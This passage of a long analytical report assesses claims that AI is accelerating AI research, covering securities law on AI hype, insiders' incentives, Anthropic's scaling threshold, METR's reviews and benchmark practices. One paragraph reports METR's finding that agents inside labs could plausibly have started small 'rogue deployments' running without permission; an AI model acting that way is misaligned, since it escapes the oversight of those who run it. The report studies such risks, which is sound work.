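US authorities have punished companies for lying to investors about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to feed its clients' data into a machine-learning system it didn't have. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said the product eliminated human order-taking, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders.

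In the most serious case, prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, in April 2025. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by saying that the app's AI completed purchases by itself. According to the charges, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand.

In each case, investigators could compare a specific statement with what the company's systems did. "We are in the AGI era" is too vague to check this way. US courts generally treat vague optimism as "puffery" that no sensible investor would rely on. Brockman also framed his claim as a personal belief. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an honest opinion isn't unlawful merely because it turns out to be wrong. A plaintiff would have to show that the speaker didn't hold the opinion, that the statement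 contained a false factual claim, or that it left out something important about the basis for the opinion.

A listed company's forecasts get extra legal protection if they come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded forecasts made in initial public offerings. A company also generally has no duty to tell investors about a breakthrough unless its silence makes something else it said misleading. The law therefore mainly restricts precise lies and does very little about vague exaggeration or secrecy.

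A prospectus is more reliable than an interview. The State of AI points out that Anthropic could talk about existential risk for years without legal consequences, whereas the risk factors in a prospectus are statements to buyers that carry legal liability. That liability discourages companies from giving false reassurance, but it also gives them a reason to list remote risks, as protection against lawsuits. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* mocked such disclosures with a draft warning that the product might cause civilisation to collapse. If a real prospectus contained a sentence like that, it would show that management considered the risk worth disclosing, but not that they thought it likely.

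### Executives, staff and people who leave

Chief executives have the largest stakes and speak for their companies, so their public statements about AGI are hard to separate from salesmanship. Researchers usually have less to gain from any one statement and more reputation to lose if colleagues think it foolish.

Safety staff have mixed interests. If a model is dangerous, their work matters more and they can ask for more time and computing power, but their employer wants to release the model. Statements deserve the most attention when they go against the interests of the speaker's own role, as when a head of sales asks for a delay or a safety researcher says that a feared ability isn't there.

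People who leave AI companies can speak more freely, but they may still own shares, or have joined a rival or a campaign. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around AGI, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. Kokotajlo's refusal is very strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that his forecasts were right.

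Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, within a year of joining. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were advancing. Someone who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would probably not have called its safety work sincere.

Confidentiality also distorts what outsiders hear, because the vaguest claims are the easiest to make public. An employee can post that AGI is here without revealing a trade secret, but usually can't publish the internal test that prompted the post or the tests the model failed.

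Whistleblower laws loosen these restrictions for some disclosures. The SEC forbids companies, including private ones, to stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to it. Now that Anthropic is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects its employees from retaliation if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. California's frontier AI law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it.

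Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to an authority or a manager about danger or lawbreaking. An engineer who tells the SEC that the company faked a demonstration for investors has good protection. An engineer who posts that the new model is less impressive than the chief executive says, or much more impressive than the public knows, may have none. A Senate bill introduced in May 2025 would protect more people, including contractors, who report AI risks, but it too concerns dangers and violations.

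### Warnings that also advertise

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic confidentially filed draft paperwork for its initial public offering. Three days later it warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and asked the world to keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The Miami Herald noted the timing, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the company was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public.

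Some critics treat such warnings as advertising. In 2025, Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, parodied the companies' message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it" (quoted in Barfield 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). *The State of AI* likewise argues that naming the danger has helped Anthropic stand out from its competitors.

A company that only wanted to impress investors could have announced that self-improvement had begun, but Anthropic said that this threshold had not yet been crossed, according to InvestmentNews' *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* (2026). An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, which was not selling shares, called Anthropic's warning "absolutely right" and said the company had understated the risks.

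What Anthropic risked by giving the warning is a better guide than the warning's tone. Anthropic didn't stop its own work, and it had already dropped its promise to do so in February. It asked for an option that would also bind its rivals, so it would lose little ground if governments agreed and almost nothing if they didn't. But inviting restrictions on its own industry days after filing to sell shares could frighten buyers. The warning was probably both sincere and useful to the company, but neither would settle whether AI is close to improving itself.

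### What an interest does to the odds

In the first worked example, an insider was 80% likely to claim AGI if it was true and 40% likely if it was false, so the claim raised a listener's estimate from 10% to 18%. Suppose the insider also owns shares, which makes them 60% likely to claim AGI if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.33, and the estimate rises only to 13%. If the insider would make the claim just as often either way, the listener should ignore it and stay at 10%. The claim would be evidence against AGI, and lower the estimate below 10%, only if the insider were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true.

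Doubters can also gain or lose by what they say. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that merely scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. Meta was competing with OpenAI at the time, and LeCun later left to found a company built on a different approach. Barfield also cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Academics seldom own shares in the laboratories, but many compete with them for attention, students and money.

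Money may not be the main reason company insiders and academics disagree. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to AFP that people optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies using them. If so, many insiders believed in AGI before they owned any shares, and their agreement with one another partly reflects who applied for the job. Universities would keep more of the doubters for the same reason.

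Knowing what a speaker stands to gain or lose is most useful for deciding which claims to check first. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Salvaggio (2026) mentions the flotation alongside a report on AI research that Anthropic had commissioned. But Salvaggio's stronger argument is about an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The human researchers who graded the agents found that they kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. That finding would count against claims of self-improvement even if nobody at Anthropic owned shares.

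## Do the labs' own measurements show that AI is speeding up AI research?

A speed-up in AI research is probably the easiest to check of the thresholds that insiders talk about, whatever the speaker stands to gain. A lab has test scores, staff numbers and computing budgets from before its researchers had much help from AI, so it can compare its pace then and now. Anthropic has also specified how large a speed-up it would treat as a warning sign. It found in April 2026 that it had not reached that level, and in November that it had.

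### Anthropic's threshold

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or its models could start improving twice as fast, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before.

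Doubling the pace of AI progress is much harder than doubling people's productivity. The productivity uplift is how many times more work people get done with AI, and the progress multiplier is how many times faster AI improves as a result. The progress multiplier is normally smaller, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to run, and because a bigger training run improves a model regardless of how fast people work.

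To count a doubling, Anthropic has to compare its pace with both the pace it would expect without much AI help and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

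This wording took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic listed the change in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The version Anthropic applied in April also set the threshold at a doubling.

### The verdict on Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release to the public, had met the threshold. The model had already reached the top of the scale on the company's automated tests, so they were little help in showing how far it was from replacing a researcher.

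The same problem had come up in November 2025, when Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, commented on Claude Opus 4.5 (quoted in the forum post *wunan's shortform*). Wijk noted that Anthropic described all its tests of AI research as close to saturated, and that heavy users of the model reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. Wijk suspected that these numbers were inflated, but complained that Anthropic offered very little evidence to rule out a dramatic speed-up.

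For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again surveyed its staff. One of the 18 people surveyed said the model could already do a researcher's job. If those 18 had been a random sample of the staff, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about 27%. Staff also reported that the model made them roughly four times as productive.

Anthropic also had a measurement that didn't depend on anyone's impressions, an index that combines its models' scores on many tests. The index had started to rise more steeply, so the models did seem to be improving faster, but this didn't show why. Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused the speedup, earlier models were responsible, because Mythos Preview didn't exist when that work took place. That is true, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, pointed out that if weaker models had already sped up the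 work, a stronger one should speed it up more.

The most useful evidence came from Anthropic's follow-up of individual cases in which staff had credited AI with major contributions to research. The contributions turned out to be smaller than they had first appeared. People seem to have credited the model with some human work, much as chemists credited polywater with properties that came from impurities. This is a good reason not to take the fourfold figure at face value, since it came from people in the same position as those who had made the exaggerated claims, though it doesn't prove that AI contributed little overall.

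Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't met the threshold. It wrote that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain from AI about ten times as large as the one it had observed.

### METR's complaints about the survey

In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's earlier argument that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 staff. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

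METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions badly framed. METR had also found in its own work that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a no, and one person is 6% of a sample of 16.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. METR and Anthropic therefore agreed largely for different reasons, which makes their agreement stronger evidence than if METR had simply accepted the survey.

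METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A yes-or-no question about whether a model can replace a researcher can't measure that partial speed-up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* doesn't cover Mythos Preview, so METR did not assess the April survey of 18 people. But that survey has the same flaw, and a sample of 18 is hardly better than one of 16.

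### If staff really were four times as fast

The fourfold figure is more alarming than the single yes, if taken at face value. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt imagines a trade in which Anthropic gives up all AI assistance and its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. If Anthropic would be indifferent to the trade, then AI is making its staff four times as fast in the sense that matters.

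To turn that into a progress multiplier, Greenblatt uses a simple formula:

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Each of the three quantities is a multiple of what it would be without AI. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour speed and computing power doubles research speed. If only the staff get faster, they increasingly have to wait for experiments. If staff become four times as fast but computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1.

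Faster research improves only the algorithms, which Greenblatt credits with about two thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from larger training runs, which don't grow faster just because staff work faster. Overall progress is then (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast as before. One year would bring about 21 months of progress at the old rate.

Greenblatt thought this very unlikely to be happening. He guessed that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, and he thought well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. His guess implies a progress multiplier of about 1.2, or about 14 months of progress in a year. He wrote that if he came to believe the fourfold figure, his median estimate of the time until AI takes over coding would fall from four years to about 1.3 years.

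The answer depends heavily on an exponent that nobody has measured. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well, and the same arithmetic then gives quite different results:

| | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress if staff are 1.55 times as fast | 1.09× | 1.18× | 1.24× |
| Progress if staff are 4 times as fast | 1.34× | 1.76× | 2.09× |
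| Staff speed-up needed to double progress | 21× | 5.3× | 3.7× |

A true fourfold speed-up would already have doubled progress in April if the exponent were 0.7, but would have fallen far short of that if it were 0.3. The uncertainty about the formula is therefore about as serious as the uncertainty about the survey.

Anthropic's own estimate fits none of these columns. Ten times the uplift it observed would be about a 40-fold speed-up. Greenblatt's formula converts that into progress more than five times as fast, although he doesn't vouch for the formula beyond a speed-up of about 30 times. Even with an exponent of 0.3, progress would be 2.35 times as fast. A 40-fold speed-up would exactly double the pace of progress only if the exponent were about 0.25, which would mean that faster staff hardly matter unless they also get more computing power.

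It seems more likely that Anthropic didn't regard its survey figure as a literal fourfold speed-up of labour. Greenblatt suggests this too, and says it would be fair enough as long as Anthropic made it clear. But then nobody has defined what the figure measures, so readers can't use it to raise or dismiss an alarm.

An internal figure that doesn't rely on staff impressions gives a result between Greenblatt's guess and the survey. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to its software as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much a researcher gets done. The argument depends on each line being as good as before and no wordier, which is a lot to assume about code written by AI, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. By Greenblatt's formula,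 doubling the speed of staff makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had succeeded. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

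This is a modest definition, and OpenAI's data suggest that its agents do a lot of work. In January the median researcher by agent use used them only a little. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. The research organisation's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays was below 1 until June, then rose to 3.1, the figure that OpenAI's finance chief later put in her pitch.

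That figure counts how long agents run, in units of eight hours. An agent that spends a day on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that does a day of useful work. Even if every agent were as good as a person, having 3.1 of them would be like having more colleagues, which Greenblatt considers much less useful than making each researcher faster. Colleagues can't share a single train of thought, and each would need computing power for experiments.

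OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Their use of Codex, the company's coding agent, grew as well. But OpenAI acknowledges that it also had far more computing power than in 2025, so this comparison can't separate the effect of Codex from the effect of the extra computing power. Researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours because so few people came. These changes may be better evidence because nobody would stage them for an announcement, although they show only that agents are good at fixing infrastructure.

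OpenAI used an AI system, an "agentic classifier", to go through researchers' sessions with AI agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI reasonably left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, but many research tasks have uncertain outcomes. The researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, and presumably gave them more of the kind that agents do well.

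People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the claim, because the definition allows for human direction, and human interns need supervision too. But a count of interventions doesn't distinguish a reminder to save a file from the idea that made the experiment work. Four to eight hours is also well short of "a few days", and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

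Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had reached its goal "according to its own metrics", which is about right. The claim is plausible, and much of the evidence for it is more specific than any evidence for "the AGI era". But OpenAI doesn't give a progress multiplier. Its evidence shows that researchers delegate a great deal of work to AI, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.

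### Google DeepMind's steady line

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, except for an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which the company attributed to more computing power and more organisational investment.

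If a lab can automate most of its coding without a visible change in its pace, then the large numbers from Anthropic and OpenAI about code and agents alone can't establish a speed-up.

A steady line doesn't quite prove that AI isn't helping, though. Improvements tend to get harder to find, so progress might have slowed without AI. To rule that out, DeepMind would need a good estimate of how fast it would have moved without its tools, and individual programmers find it hard to make that estimate about their own work.

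That may partly explain why DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. He meant AI helping to build its successors, which is a fairly loose use of the term. AI could be a major factor in gains that still follow the old trend. DeepMind's pace may also have changed in the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken more freely in an interview than researchers do in a report. The October finding deserves more weight than his remark because it came with figures that would have looked different if the pace had jumped.

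### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

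METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the argument rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

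That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. This affects whether a rise from 50 to 60 on the index is as big an improvement as one from 60 to 70. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumption, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

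The figure also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do. DeepMind's steady index is consistent with either a smaller speed-up across the industry or one that has happened mostly at Anthropic.

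METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the speed-up. It judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR's guess was that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but it called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it.

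If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, Anthropic's staff would have to work a little over four times as fast to produce that speed-up, a figure Greenblatt thought very unlikely in the spring. With METR's low figure of 1.3 instead, the staff would be less than twice as fast, and with its high figure of 3, about nine times as fast. METR's estimate is therefore much less precise than "twice as fast" suggests.

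Anthropic's staff gave a higher number. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. A true twelvefold speed-up of labour would make progress nearly three times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and if anything that seems to give them too much weight. Colleagues can see each other's emoji, so the votes weren't independent, and respondents were judging their own tasks, which tends to give a higher figure than other measures of uplift.

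In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) takes the poll more seriously. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Starting from the doubled pace of progress, she reasons that algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast, because they account for only part of that progress. If labour and computing power matter about equally for finding better algorithms, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that, four to nine times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the labour speed-up today may be about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain.

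Cotra is surprised by how well this matches the staff's estimate of 12. The match is weak support, because she says the true figure could be well above or below ten. But her argument does show that if METR's central estimate is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers much more than sceptics guessed in the spring.

People who had expected less found this hard to dismiss. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An evaluator who reports a bigger effect than they expected is more persuasive than one who confirms their own forecast. METR seems to have found something it wasn't looking for, unlike Blondlot's colleagues and Barnes.

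Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, which weakens the published evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measurements and details of possible bottlenecks. So the index, which METR could discuss openly, may not be its best evidence, and its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up are largely hidden. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still thinks the central finding is significant, and points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

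AP (2026) left out some of these limits when it wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The sentence doesn't mention that the finding was for clearly specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to messier real-world work. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" there. One of them said that researchers sometimes used to skip ideas that needed a day or two of programming before anyone could test them, and that with AI's help they now test far more ideas.

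AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic by enough to matter. METR mostly describes people doing research faster with AI's help, which is at most an early stage of recursive self-improvement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, said something similar, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

### How Anthropic went from no to yes

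Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

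"Less than 2" is accurate for 1.97, but a reader would probably have imagined something like 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

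Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be low. It said the model was "well below" its human researchers and engineers, and sped up research "in line with current trends". But if the current trend was already nearly twice the old pace, a model could be in line with it and still push Anthropic over the threshold. Later in September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in a card for one of its smaller Haiku models.

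The next changes came in Anthropic's filings to sell shares. In late October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had already been late to notice one, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Insiders therefore don't always announce a change too early, since these ones missed a speed-up in their own laboratory while it was happening.

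On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026), which had tested a version of the model in September, also thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR drafted its summary for the system card, and Anthropic could then edit it before METR approved the final version.

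One day later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner, who compared the filings, explains why both statements can be true. The system card covered a single model, while the determination of 10 November was based on the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A headline saying that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI-driven research would therefore be accurate but mislead most readers, who would assume that the doubling had been observed. Anthropic has a good reason for including forecasts. Test scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind them is over, so a company that waits for proof will always put its safeguards in place late. But because the rule is designed to give early warning, crossing the threshold doesn't settle whether the doubling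 has happened yet.

METR's finding from five days earlier doesn't settle the question either. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy also calls for a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic made without much help from AI. If Anthropic was unusually slow for part of that earlier period, its pace could have doubled by METR's measure and still fallen short by the policy's. Cotra read the same two documents and thought the threshold had already been crossed, but her opinion adds little to METR's because she relied on its report.

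The determination has some marks of a sincere claim. Anthropic made it in a prospectus, which carries legal risk, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. It also comes with plans that cost money, such as recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. However, the prospectus was the document that investors were most likely to read that week. Readers wouldn't need to guess at Anthropic's motive if they could check the forecast, but Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but couldn't publish them.

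## Who can check a claim about a system the public cannot use?

METR's researchers read internal Anthropic documents that nobody else outside the company has seen, but readers of their report have to take METR's word for what those documents contain. Most checks on unreleased AI systems require outsiders to trust the checker in this way. Such a check is worthwhile if the checker has better evidence than other outsiders and less reason to exaggerate than the laboratory.

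### From a demonstration to a replication

A demonstration is the weakest form of check. It catches claims with no basis, which is occasionally enough. After Wilbur Wright circled a racecourse in front of a crowd, nobody could seriously claim that his machine didn't fly. But a laboratory chooses what to show, and outsiders rarely learn how many attempts it made first. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, and the company needs only one good recording. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has clips of the model using a computer, labeled "edited excerpts" in a footnote. Such editing is normal for a product launch, but a viewer can't tell from the clips how often the model fails.

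A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so failures count too. A laboratory that runs the benchmark itself can still choose flattering settings, and the tasks may have been in the model's training data. OpenAI had that concern about a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, so it built a similar test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new one. The new tasks may have been harder, but anyone who had seen only the perfect score would have overestimated the model.

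Laboratories do publish some unflattering scores. OpenAI's launch page lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 on a general capability index, ahead of Astra at 61.2.

A stronger check is a held-out test, in which an outside group keeps the tasks secret and runs the test itself. This catches memorised answers, lenient marking and selective reporting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on one such test, says the organisers report top scores only on hidden tasks, to reduce the risk that someone has tuned a system to the questions. A held-out test misses whatever its tasks don't cover. It also usually examines a finished model, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

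Evaluators with inside access can examine unreleased models, training records and the company's own monitoring, and can catch mismatches between a company's announcements and its records. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very robust. Nobody could have established that from the public models alone. But evaluators may miss whatever the company doesn't let them see, and readers can't repeat their work.

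In a replication, another group tries to get the same result with its own equipment. This catches flukes, faulty instruments and fraud, but it can miss an error that everyone copies, as with polywater. Outsiders can't replicate a result that depends on running an unreleased model, but they can check some of the model's output, such as a machine-checked proof.

This order is approximate because the checks catch different errors. A hidden set of puzzles is better protected against cheating than 11 weeks of interviews at Anthropic, but the interviews are much better evidence about whether AI is speeding up research there.

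### A benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had scored about 25%.

Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding some of them from OpenAI so that it could check.

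When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI's 25% came from a different model, which it tested in December, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated, and the 25% may have been accurate for a system that the public never used. But anyone who used it to judge the released model would have overestimated its score by more than a factor of two.

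Hiding the funding did more damage than the funding itself. Good benchmarks are expensive, and AI companies have the money and a use for the results. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs another well-known series of tests, also takes donations from AI companies, but it names its donors, and it announced that five AI companies were sponsoring its latest benchmark. Under its published policy, sponsors can't see the hidden tasks or delay a result, and three outside academics review its methods.

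### One model, two scores

That latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. The benchmark measures whether a player finishes and how many actions they need.

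A language model can't play such a game without a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what information it keeps between them. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other lets the model use memory features that its developer designed. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

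ARC Prize reports its September results for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November results for Astra's successor in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 100% result shows that a product, GPT-6.2 Astra combined with OpenAI's memory software, can work out unfamiliar games of this kind very efficiently. The earlier Astra had already needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

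The 70.3% is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. It also shows that the model still scores considerably lower when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these standard conditions, and GPT-6.2 Astra hasn't done that. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model was AGI, as ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark.

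The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The adapted harness stores the model's reasoning, but the model still has to solve the game. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so this harness arguably gives the fairer comparison with humans.

OpenAI's presentation of the score is easier to criticise. Its launch page gave 99.9% for Astra, with a footnote about the setup, and 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the official harness, which according to The Decoder discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI had complained about this and claimed that Sol, with the same two memory features, could beat Claude Opus 5, which the launch page lists at 30.2%. So the increase from 7.8% to 99.9% came from both a better model and a better setup. Astra's 62.7% is the fairer comparison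 with Sol's 7.8%, and it is still a very large improvement. Readers could find this out quickly because ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day.

The November headline, that a model had scored 100% for the first time, represents a gain of a tenth of a point. A test can't show much further progress once a system has nearly maxed it out. On the standard harness the gain was 7.6 points, but some of that could be luck, because ARC Prize uses a single run. Astra's standard scores were also rather erratic, at 35.2% with its reasoning effort set to "none" and 17.5% with it set to "low".

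To test a model that runs only on OpenAI's computers, ARC Prize has to send the hidden games there. It requires companies not to keep the data but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, so it calls this set "semi-private" and releases a new benchmark roughly every year.

### Evaluators inside the companies

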